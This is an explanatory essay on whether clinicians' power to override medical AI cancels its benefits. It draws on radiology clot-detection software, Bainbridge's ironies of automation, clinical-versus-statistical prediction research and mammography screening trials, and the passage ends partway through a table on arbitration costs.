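# Human override of medical AI and whether it defeats the purpose of automation

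## What it means to overrule a medical AI, and why that may cancel its benefit

Medical AI systems read scans, estimate risks, and recommend or start treatments. Human override is a clinician's power to reject or change the system's output. Regulators and many clinicians want hospitals to preserve that power. An old objection is that preserving it defeats the purpose of automation.

When a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath, doctors may suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs, and order a CT scan with a dye that turns the blood vessels white. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes how such scans are handled at a large academic health system that installed clot-detection software at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The software processes each scan as it enters the radiologists'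 queue and returns either "clot" or "no clot". A scan marked "clot" moves to the top of the queue, and the radiologist sees a bright orange alert with a preview of the suspicious image under a heat map. A scan marked "no clot" keeps its place and gets a grey marker. In both cases the radiologist makes the diagnosis, using hundreds of cross-sectional images in which a clot appears as a dark area inside a white vessel.

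Suppose she looks at the spot under the heat map and concludes that the patient's breathing blurred the image. She signs a report that finds no embolism, so the alert does not lead to treatment with blood thinners. She has overruled the software, as radiologists in that health system did with roughly one alert in six. She can also overrule it in the other direction, by diagnosing a clot where the software found none. The risks of the two decisions differ, because pulmonary embolism kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of those treated appropriately, while a patient wrongly diagnosed with a clot faces the bleeding risk of blood thinners without any benefit.

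An override is a human's rejection or change of an AI system's output, before or after that output takes effect. It counts as an override whether or not the human was right, and however much thought she gave it. If the AI was correct, the override is called false. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues count an override wherever the signed report differs from the software's answer, even if the radiologist reached her own conclusion and never looked at the alert. *Article 14* of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, lists separately the powers not to use a high-risk system, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt it with a stop button.

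### Four levels of control

The simplest way to tell one arrangement from another is to ask what happens to the patient if the clinician does nothing.

| Level of control | Who decides the individual case | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | The clinician, without AI | There is no decision |
| AI-assisted decision | The clinician, with the AI's advice | The advice has no effect |
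| AI decision with override | The AI, unless a human steps in | The AI's decision stands |
| Autonomous decision | The AI | The AI's decision stands, and no human reviews the case |

Engineers say that a human is "in the loop" when she must approve each decision, as a clinician does in an AI-assisted decision. She is "on the loop" when she watches and can intervene, as in an AI decision with override.

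Diagnosis with the clot software is an AI-assisted decision, because a radiologist has to sign every diagnosis. But the software also reorders the queue without anyone's approval, and a radiologist who disagrees has to open a different scan herself. The reordering is an AI decision with override, though a minor one. It also mattered little in practice, because for the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan. The level of control therefore depends on the output, and one product may have outputs at several levels.

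Medical AI usually assists with decisions rather than making them alone. In the most common arrangement, the tool calculates and recommends a treatment, and the clinician decides whether to act on it after talking to the patient. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), a white paper from a British research project, reports that NHS England, regulatory agencies and the World Health Organization all endorse systems that support clinicians over systems that replace them. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) finds no current system that runs an entire clinical workflow by itself, from checking image quality to scheduling the follow-up. However, some software makes narrower decisions autonomously, and Utah has allowed a trial of its use for renewing prescriptions.

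Other scales divide the range differently. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) has six steps, from no AI to no human involvement. The labels can mislead, especially "autonomous". The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to describing AI in the codes US physicians use to report their services, has three levels of "autonomous" software. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a physician must implement or reject it, which is an AI-assisted decision in the table above. At Level II, the physician must have a reasonable opportunity to cancel an impending action. At Level III, the software starts the action, which continues unless a physician intervenes.

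The timing of a physician's chance to override medical AI can matter greatly, and a wording change in May 2026 made that timing explicit. In the earlier text of AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, Level II software "initiates" diagnosis or management with an alert or an opportunity for override, but it was unclear whether the physician could intervene before the patient felt any effect. The new text places that opportunity before implementation. The distinction now has practical consequences for American billing. According to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the code set had one AI-classified code in 2021, and the panel has since accepted 43.

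If a clinician must approve an AI's decision before it takes effect, the patient has to wait for her, but an AI error does no harm unless she approves it. With a Level II veto window, the decision takes effect unless she objects, so an error goes through if she does nothing. Reversing a decision afterwards helps only if somebody can undo the action, which is impossible with a dose of a clot-dissolving drug. A radiologist can amend a signed report the next morning, but the patient may already have spent the night on blood thinners. Lawton and colleagues developed six models of decision support for simulated consultations. In the most hands-off model, the tool dealt with patients outside the consulting room and the clinician approved or vetoed its decisions later.

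The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* criticizes the idea of "levels of automation" for assuming that people lose control to the extent that machines gain it. That criticism is fair for any scale that claims to measure control in general. A clinician may well have more actual control over a system that acts by itself and alerts her clearly than over an advisory system whose advice she has no time to read. The four levels in the table show only whose decision stands in a single case when nobody intervenes.

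### What automation in medicine is for

Whether override defeats the purpose of automation depends on what the purpose is, and hospitals have several.

Speed is the most obvious benefit. The clot software puts suspected clots first because an untreated clot can kill. Lower cost is closely related, since the hospital can use the hours clinicians save elsewhere or avoid paying for them. Vendors and hospitals talk about this less openly, perhaps because patients may not share in the savings. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in a review of complacency in using clinical software, mention a lawsuit against United Healthcare, the American insurer, over an algorithm that allegedly kept choosing the least expensive discharge plan.

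Medical AI is also meant to improve accuracy. Lawton and colleagues point out that a patient's record now holds more data than a responsible practitioner can reasonably consider. Software can find patterns in that data that people miss. Janhonen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which computerised decision support improved both patients' care and their outcomes. A hospital may also want consistency, so that a patient's treatment does not depend on who is on duty. The NHS Long Term Plan of 2019 recommended AI partly to remove unwarranted variation in care. Override is especially hard to reconcile with this aim, because clinicians who each overrule the system on their own judgement bring back some of the variation.

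AI can also improve access to diagnosis where clinicians are scarce and the alternative may be a long wait or no diagnosis. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on autonomous diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, nevertheless treats override as a condition of deployment. However well the system performs technically, a patient or clinician must be able to have a human professional review its output before anyone acts on it. The paper rejects the idea that this option is a luxury for well-resourced health systems. But each review takes up the time of professionals who are already in short supply.

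### The dilemma

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a change in the clinician's job from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output. She no longer works out the diagnosis or writes the message from scratch. She accepts, rejects or revises what the software offers, and she is the last filter before it reaches the patient. Ideally the hospital gets the efficiency of the machine together with the judgement of the human. The objection is that it cannot have both:

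1. The purpose of automating a clinical decision is to save clinicians' labour.
2. Either the clinician checks the system's output in every case, or she does not.
3. If she checks every case, she spends about as much labour as she would have spent deciding the cases herself, and automation saves nothing.
4. If she does not check every case, her override is nominal: it exists formally, but she has no basis on which to use it.
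5. Therefore either automation has lost its purpose or the override is nominal.

Put more bluntly, override is either wasteful or empty.

Clinicians' review of AI recommendations can become a formality. According to AHRQ, hospitals often introduce AI to lighten clinicians' mental load, and clinicians may get that relief by reviewing its output less carefully. This contributes to automation bias, the habit of following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. Janhonen and colleagues argue that some algorithms are so complex and opaque that no human could assess the factors behind a recommendation in the time that clinical work allows. In their view, a clinician who "adopts" such a recommendation has not decided anything. They call this decision substitution, and they think pressure for productivity will tempt clinicians into it even where the vendor sells the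 tool as decision support. The same problem arises with AI agents outside medicine, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists as an open question how to prevent "meaningless approvals" by users who have stopped paying attention.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The objection predates today's medical AI. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, set out both halves of it in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks. She starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. In practice, the operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

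People are bad at this kind of monitoring. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't help either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

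Taking over is harder still, because skills fade without use. An expert operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, and she has to take over when something unusual has happened and the plant needs more skill than normal. She also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a monitor who must act at once doesn't have that time. Bainbridge adds that the first generation of monitors relies on skills from years of manual work, which later generations will not have.

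The irony Bainbridge calls more serious is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it does the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. She can only ask whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the task, her sense of what is acceptable is a doubtful guide. Bainbridge writes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". Designers could make checking possible by having the computer decide in a way, and at a rate, that a person can follow, even where another method would be more efficient. Allowing for override would then slow the machine as well as take up the human's time.

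To support the wasteful half of the dilemma, Bainbridge cites a study by A. R. Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid than without it, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. This evidence is thin. Her source is a 1980 symposium talk, and she also cites a cockpit simulation by Ephrath and a colleague in which the autopilot improved control in a complex environment, although pilots did better by hand on a single simple task. She thinks computer aid works best when the human's workload is high.

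The claim about attention has lasted longer. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, says in a design standard that users cannot stay aware of a system's state passively, and it tells designers to give them an active role at every level of automation. A radiologist's work differs from watching a dial because the scan stays still, she can look at it twice, and as long as she reads the images herself she is practising the skill she would need in order to disagree. Bainbridge's argument about vigilance therefore applies to her less directly than the arguments about fading skill and about judging a system that may be better than its judge. All three apply more strongly the closer she comes to merely approving the AI's readings. Bainbridge thought that combining automation with operators would take more ingenuity than automation alone, but she did not conclude that companies should give up on either.

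### Three assumptions

The argument in the numbered premises is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 2 is true by logic, but each of the others contains an assumption about clinical work. Let *d* be the time a clinician takes to decide a case without AI, *c* the time she takes to check the AI's output, and *s* the share of cases she checks. The average time saved per case is *d* − *sc*. Two of the dilemma's assumptions are that *c* = *d* and *s* = 1, which together make the saving zero.

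Setting *c* equal to *d*, as premise 3 requires, assumes that checking takes about as long as deciding. This is true for a radiologist who goes through the same hundreds of images whatever the software has found, but not for one who could decide by looking at the highlighted slice. Ephrath's operators decided for themselves and then checked the computer, so *c* was greater than *d* and the saving was negative.

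Setting *s* equal to 1 assumes that an override is real only if every case is checked. Premise 4 depends on this assumption, because it groups a clinician who reviews the most doubtful tenth of cases with one who reviews none. Some published requirements are less strict. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* describes a way for a patient or clinician to request a review, and for Level III software the AMA envisions a physician who looks at performance over many interventions.

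The remaining assumption, in premise 1, is that saving labour is the only purpose of automation. The notation cannot show this assumption because it measures only time. A hospital that bought the clot software to miss fewer clots would judge it by the number missed and might accept a *c* as large as *d*, but a hospital that bought it to staff the night shift with one fewer radiologist would not accept that.

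## When a human veto lowers the error rate and when it raises it

A hospital that bought the clot software to miss fewer clots may be willing to pay a radiologist to check every scan if her checking reduces the number of errors. But her checking may increase it instead, because each time she overrules the software, she either corrects a mistake or makes one. Whether she corrects more mistakes than she makes depends partly on her skill and partly on how often the software is wrong.

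### The break-even point

Let *e* be the AI's error rate. Let *d*, which here stands for detection and no longer for deciding time, be the share of the AI's errors that the human catches and corrects. Let *f* be the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. Two groups of errors remain after review: the AI's errors that she missed, *e*(1 − *d*), and the errors she introduced, (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

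*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Solving for *e* gives the condition

*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

Suppose a radiologist reviewing scans catches 60% of the software's errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct outputs. With these illustrative figures, the radiologist's veto lowers the overall error rate if the software is wrong on more than about 3.2% of scans, and raises it if the software is wrong on fewer.

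| AI's error rate | Errors by the AI alone | Errors review removes | Errors review adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| 3.2% (break-even) | 323 | 194 | 194 | 323 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 |

Her review produces a net gain of 110 correct diagnoses when the software's error rate is 5%, but a net loss of 138 when it is 1%. Her skill is the same in every row, but with the better software she has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to spoil. She still wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs, which now introduces more errors than she corrects.

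Equivalently, review lowers the error rate exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. In the first row, 300 of her 490 overrides are right (61%), and in the last row, 60 of 258 are (23%). A hospital can therefore check whether review helps by auditing a sample of overrides, without knowing the AI's error rate, if it can later find out what was wrong with each patient.

### When one kind of error is worse

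So far every error has counted the same, but a missed clot is usually more dangerous than a needless course of blood thinners. Suppose the software has marked 10,000 scans "no clot", 1% of them wrongly, and a missed clot does ten times the harm of a false diagnosis. With the same *d* and *f*, the radiologist finds 60 of the 100 missed clots and diagnoses 198 that do not exist. Counting each false diagnosis as one unit of harm, she has removed 600 units and added 198, so patients are better off even though the total number of errors has risen.

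If a missed clot does *w* times the harm of a false diagnosis, the break-even point for reviewing "no clot" outputs is *f* / (*wd* + *f*). With *w* at 10, it falls from 3.2% to about 0.33%. For alerts, a radiologist who wrongly dismisses one misses a clot, so the break-even point becomes *wf* / (*d* + *wf*), which is 25%. If fewer than a quarter of the alerts are false, letting her dismiss them does more harm than good. The case for letting the same radiologist override the same software may therefore be strong for "no clot" outputs and weak for alerts.

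Anyone can justify review at almost any error rate by choosing a large enough weight *w*, so the choice of *w* has to be justified separately. For pulmonary embolism, that justification would start with the difference in mortality between untreated and treated patients, then subtract the harm that blood thinners do to people who never had a clot.

### The broken leg

The classic defence of override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' judgement with statistical formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are rare, and even a well-built formula cannot account for something that never came up in its data. A clinical equivalent would be a tool that recommends a blood thinner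 for a patient who has just told the nurse that she is vomiting blood, before anyone has entered this in her record.

The example is persuasive because the fact is decisive and hard to misjudge. A clinician who overrules the AI only for facts like this has an *f* close to zero, so she can lower the error rate even if she catches few errors. Suppose she catches one error in ten and wrongly overrules one correct output in 2,000. Over 10,000 scans with a 1% error rate, she removes 10 errors and adds about 5. The busier reviewer in the table caught six times as many errors but added more than she removed.

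A radiologist who dismisses an alert because the patient's breathing blurred the image has the same information as the software but interprets it differently. She may well be right, but her case for overruling the software depends on her reading such images better than it does, which is the point in dispute.

### Clinicians against formulas

If clinicians often recognised decisive facts that formulas lacked, their predictions should be more accurate than the formulas'. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies that compared the two methods on predictions about human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation or a table, that always gives the same answer for the same data. On average it was about 10% more accurate than clinicians' judgement, and it substantially outperformed them in 33% to 47%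 of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, had given a simpler tally of the same literature. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference was at least comparable to that between 50% and 60% correct. Of 136 studies, 64 favoured the mechanical method, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinicians. They had hoped to find areas in which clinicians do better, but the eight studies had no obvious characteristics in common. Clinicians' experience made little or no difference.

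In most of these studies the clinicians had all the formula's data and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians did. A 1943 study compared college counsellors with an equation that used two variables, an aptitude test and school grades. The counsellors also had personality scores and an eight-page form about each student, and they interviewed the students. They predicted the women's grades about as well as the equation did and the men's grades less well. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, a 30-item scale correctly predicted 90% of the remissions, while the psychiatrists predicted 52%. Many items on that scale were impressions of the kind psychiatrists form in their daily work. Evidently the clinicians' observations were useful, but the scale combined them more accurately than the psychiatrists did.

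This literature doesn't settle the question of override, because it compares a clinician alone with a formula alone. A clinician who sees the formula's answer and may change it could do better than either. Rare broken-leg cases would also barely affect the results. The cautious reviewer described above improves the result by five scans in 10,000, far too small a difference for Grove and Meehl to have counted. The studies do undermine the common assumption that a clinician who knows more than the AI will therefore be right when she disagrees with it.

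Grove and Meehl are impatient with clinicians who reply that they use both a formula and their own judgment. Someone still has to combine the facts about a patient into one prediction. If the formula and the clinician disagree, only one can prevail, and a right of override establishes in advance that the clinician can.

### When two judges are worse than one

A hospital that knows how accurate its clinicians and its AI are separately still can't tell how accurate they will be together. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) illustrates this with three invented cases of medical prediction. In each case, the average loss (a measure of error) is 0.75 for the human alone and 0.5 for the algorithm alone. The human using the algorithm has an average loss of 0.79 in one case, 0.53 in another and 0.45 in the third. Only the third case shows complementarity, meaning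 that the human and AI do better together than either does alone.

Each case has two equally common types of patient, and the human is worse than the algorithm on one type and better on the other. Her loss is 0.79 when she gives her own judgement 90% of the weight where she is worse and 10% where she is better. With more sensible weights of 25% and 75%, her loss drops to 0.53, still above the algorithm's. Those weights beat the algorithm only when Donahue and colleagues make the human and the algorithm differ more sharply from one type of patient to the other. Even then, the combination does worse than the human alone on the type she is good at, with a loss of 0.46 compared with 0.35.

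In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) argue that a competent doctor can use good advice badly because she and the AI share evidence. In their model, the doctor and the AI each see some of the available clues about a patient, and the overlap is the proportion of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. A doctor who combined everything correctly could never do worse for having seen the AI's advice, because she could ignore it. The doctor in the model makes one mistake, known as correlation neglect, which is to treat the AI's advice as independent of her own evidence even when both come from the same clues.

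A doctor who mistakes the AI's agreement for independent confirmation can greatly overestimate the chance of disease. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. Amin and colleagues calculate that the chance of disease is 6.5% after a flag from one of them and 83% after independent flags from both. But if both are looking at the same smudge on the same X-ray, and the AI flags exactly what the doctor flags, its agreement adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who assumes the flags are independent will believe it is 83% and may start treatment.

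In general, the benefit of AI advice equals the value of what it adds to the doctor's knowledge minus a penalty for using the advice badly. The paper uses this difference to distinguish four partly overlapping regimes. In augmentation, the doctor does better with the AI than without it, and in impairment, worse. In complementarity, the doctor with the AI does better than either the doctor or the AI alone. In automation, the AI alone does best.

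The regime depends on the overlap, λ, and on the precision of the AI's signal, which is the inverse of its variance. Under correlation neglect the expected squared error of the doctor with the AI is

1/*T* + 2λτ/*T*²

where τ is the AI's precision and *T* is the sum of the AI's precision, the doctor's precision and the precision of what was known beforehand. The second term is the cost of overlap. With λ at two-thirds and the other two precisions set to 1, the formula gives these errors:

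| AI's precision | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Doctor alone (impairment) |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | Doctor with AI (complementarity) |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | AI alone (automation) |

The weak AI in the first row mostly repeats what the doctor already knows, and she counts that information twice. In the last row, she gains from the AI's advice, so this is also augmentation, but the AI alone has a smaller error than the two together. If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps her. If the overlap is above three-quarters, with these settings, no AI can make the pair more accurate than both the doctor alone and the AI alone.

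The model covers AI-assisted decisions rather than vetoes, but overlap matters for a veto too. An image that misled the software may well mislead a radiologist who has no other information, so shared evidence tends to lower *d*. Her review is probably more useful when she knows something about the patient that isn't in the scan.

### Does better AI make the veto harmful?

Amin and colleagues conclude from their model that "automation is inevitable" if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. This conclusion also depends on the size of the overlap. If the overlap is zero, there is no penalty, and the doctor with the AI always beats the AI alone. If it is small, the AI has to be far better than the doctor before it does best alone. With an overlap of 10% and the same settings as in the table, the AI needs about 5.7 times the doctor's precision.

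The AI may never become precise enough to do better without the doctor. In the model, an AI improves by using more of the clues it has access to, and it can't go beyond them. If all of those clues together would make it only five times as precise as the doctor, the doctor with the AI remains the best arrangement however good the software becomes. The clues it lacks include Meehl's broken leg and what a clinician notices at the bedside. A hospital can give it some of these through new sensors or fuller records, which would strengthen the case for automation.

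The other condition is that people do not change. The paper assumes that the doctor always makes the same mistake, and leaves modeling how she might learn to future work. The matching assumption in the break-even formula would be that *d* and *f* stay fixed while *e* falls. Review would then become harmful once *e* was low enough, at least if all errors count equally. But *d* and *f* are not fixed, and *d* may get worse as the AI gets better.

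The most direct evidence comes from face recognition, where software sometimes matches photographs of two different people and a human reviewer is supposed to catch the error. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that reviewers caught a smaller share of these false matches as the software's settings became stricter. At the strictest setting, which allows one false match in 100,000 pairs of different people, their detection rate fell by more than half compared with lower settings, presumably because the remaining errors are also harder for people to spot. Detection also varied significantly between algorithms of comparable accuracy. If the same holds for medical scans, a hospital could not infer *d* from a vendor's accuracy figures.

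A fall of that size would change the result in the radiology example. Suppose an upgrade cuts the software's error rate from 5% to 4%. If the radiologist still catches 60% of its errors, she removes 240 errors and adds 192, so her review still lowers the total. If the remaining errors are harder to spot and she catches only 30%, she removes 120 and still adds 192. Halving *d* raises the break-even error rate from 3.2% to 6.25%, so her review now does more harm than good when the software's error rate is 4%.

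Rare errors are also harder to detect. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of high-stakes AI output, notes that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It also cites Bastani and Cachon's analysis, in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. The AI's answer can mislead reviewers too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. Bainbridge's point about fading skills is another reason to expect reviewers to miss errors.

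An experiment on lie detection suggests that *f* can be far above 2%. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy were only 76% accurate themselves. They must have overruled at least about 15% of its correct answers, and more if they caught any of its errors. Even with information about the model's accuracy and confidence, they did not match it. Specialists reading scans may overrule AI much less often, and how often clinicians do so in practice, and how often they are right, has to be measured separately.

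Training might improve both quantities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers practise on cases in which the AI is known to be wrong, and that overriding it should not harm their careers. This practice could raise *d*, but it might also raise *f* if reviewers learn to expect errors everywhere. A hospital would have to measure both, and it can't measure *f* by testing reviewers only on the AI's mistakes.

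Reviewers would also have to keep improving, because the ratio of *f* to *d* must fall about as fast as the AI's error rate. With *d* at 60%, review at a 1% error rate reduces errors only if *f* is below about 0.6%. At an error rate of 0.1%, *f* must be below 0.06%, or about one false override in 1,700 correct outputs. The cautious clinician who overrules only for broken legs has an *f* of 0.05%, but she catches only one error in ten. Over 10,000 scans at this lower error rate, she would remove one error and add five, so her veto would be worth keeping only if the error she removed was more than five times as harmful as each one she added.

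## How much time is left after the human check

Every veto costs clinicians' time, including one that lowers the error rate. A hospital that bought the AI to save labour gets a saving only if checking the answers and redoing the rejected cases takes less time than doing every case by hand. Let *m* be the time a case takes by hand and *c* the time it takes to check the AI's answer. Let *p* be the share of answers the clinician overrides, and *r* the time she needs to redo one of those cases. The AI saves labour only if

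*c* + *pr* < *m*

A clinician might take 10 minutes to do a task without AI. If checking the AI's output takes 3 minutes and she redoes 10% of cases in full, the average case takes 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 minutes, a saving of 60%. If the check takes 9 minutes, the average is 10 minutes and she saves no time.

| Time to check | Share redone in full | Average time per case | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 10% | 4 minutes | 60% |
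| 3 minutes | 40% | 7 minutes | 30% |
| 6 minutes | 10% | 7 minutes | 30% |
| 9 minutes | 10% | 10 minutes | none |
| 9 minutes | 30% | 12 minutes | a loss of 20% |

In the first row, checking takes three of the four minutes. An AI that never needed correcting would save only one minute more, unless she also checked faster because she trusted it. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to the time a hospital will save. The saving depends more on whether a clinician can verify an answer without repeating the work behind it. When the clot software raises an alert, a radiologist may be able to verify it from the highlighted slice, but confirming a "no clot" answer requires going through all the images.

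The time to redo a case also varies. Dismissing an alert may take one click, so *r* is close to zero. If the hospital requires a second opinion before anyone overrules the software, *r* may be larger than *m*.

### Time per case, caseloads and waiting

Saving time on each case does not always let a clinician see more patients. Preiksaitis (2026) studied an ambient AI scribe, software that drafts the medical note from the conversation with the patient, in one emergency department. Using it for 20 patients in an eight-hour shift was associated with about 24 minutes less documentation. A physician who sees 20 patients in that time spends an average of 24 minutes on each, so the saving is in principle enough for one more patient. But she saves just over a minute per patient, and may reasonably use that time to finish her shift on time.

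Patients' waiting time can change by much more than the time per case. Suppose a radiologist can read ten scans an hour on average and nine arrive. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random reading times, the average time from a scan's arrival to its report is 1/(10 − 9), or one hour. If AI lets her read eleven an hour, this falls to 1/(11 − 9), or half an hour, even though she spends only 9% less time on each scan. If the hospital then uses the gain to increase her caseload to ten scans an hour, the wait returns to one hour.

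Patients can also wait less when clinicians save no time. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, reports on a deployed system that detected a severe type of heart attack in real time and shortened the time from the patient's arrival to the procedure to open the blocked artery. The cardiologist's work on that patient may take as long as before, but it starts earlier.

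### One reader instead of two

The largest randomised test of AI's effect on clinicians' workload is the Swedish MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial. European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, but MASAI used software to decide which mammograms needed both. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

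The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were to read the images without these marks first, though they saw the risk score from the start. For the top 1% or so of examinations, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

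| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With the software, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Being able to overrule the software helped them keep false alarms down. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in its highest-risk group and cleared about 400 others, despite the instruction to recall them.

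The last row comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026), which reports the trial's final results. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers are the best available sign of what screening missed. The trial mainly tested whether removing a reader would raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it did not. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless describes the result as "fewer missed cancer cases".

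In the final results, the sensitivity of screening (the share of cancers it catches) was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The gain came mostly from additional cancers found at screening. Some of these might never have caused harm, though Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

### From readings to hours

MASAI reduced work by removing a second human check. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the number of initial readings could not fall by more than half, however good the software was. In the Capital Region of Denmark, where software selected about 70% of mammograms for single reading, the reading workload fell by 33.5%, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. That is close to the 35% expected from removing one of two readings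 for 70% of women. The Danish figures compare women screened before and after the software arrived, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial. A programme with only one reader per mammogram could save time only if that reader worked faster.

The MASAI trial counted readings but did not time them. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues estimate that the AI group needed 4.6 fewer months of one radiologist's work in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women. They assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour in both groups. At that speed, the 48,444 fewer readings in the full trial would save about 970 hours.

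Radiologists may read more slowly with AI because they have risk scores and marked areas to consider, which would reduce the time saved. But each reading would have to take 79% longer, 129 seconds instead of 72, to eliminate the saving. A slowdown that large seems unlikely because most examinations have no marks.

The count could still overstate the hours saved, because the eliminated second readings were of lower-risk mammograms, which radiologists probably read quickly. In a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. The tagged examinations were 56.7% of the total but, on these averages, took about 43% of the reading time.

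Radiologists may have read the tagged mammograms faster, in 39 seconds rather than 67, because the tag reassured them or because normal mammograms are easy to read. The German study could not measure reading times in its control group, so it cannot separate these explanations, and the difference should not be treated as time saved by AI.

Most of the remaining work in MASAI found very few cancers. In the analysis by Lång and colleagues, the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7 accounted for about two-thirds of all readings in the AI group. Radiologists found six cancers among them, about one per 5,000 examinations, compared with one per 14 among women with a score of 10.

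### When disagreements need a meeting

In breast screening, replacing the second radiologist with AI removes one reading per woman, but it can create more disagreements. When the two readers disagree, the case often goes to arbitration, where another radiologist or a panel decides. This raises both *p* and *r* in the time formula, since an arbitration takes much longer than a reading.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that, at two screening centres, human readings fell from 91,204 to 45,602 with AI as the second reader, while arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283. On the study's assumption that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the 1,834 additional arbitrations take as long as 9,170 readings. This offsets a fifth of the time the AI saved and lowers the estimated reduction in reading time from 50% to 40%.

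That is a modest loss, but a more sensitive setting on the software can make it much larger. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, lists one study that tried two settings. At the first, the share of women whose mammograms went to arbitration rose by 15 percentage points, and at the second, which produced fewer false alarms, by 5. If an arbitration again takes as long as five readings, the effect on 100 women is:

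| Software setting | Readings saved | Cost of additional arbitrations, in readings | Net saving, in readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| More false alarms | 100 | 75 | 25 |
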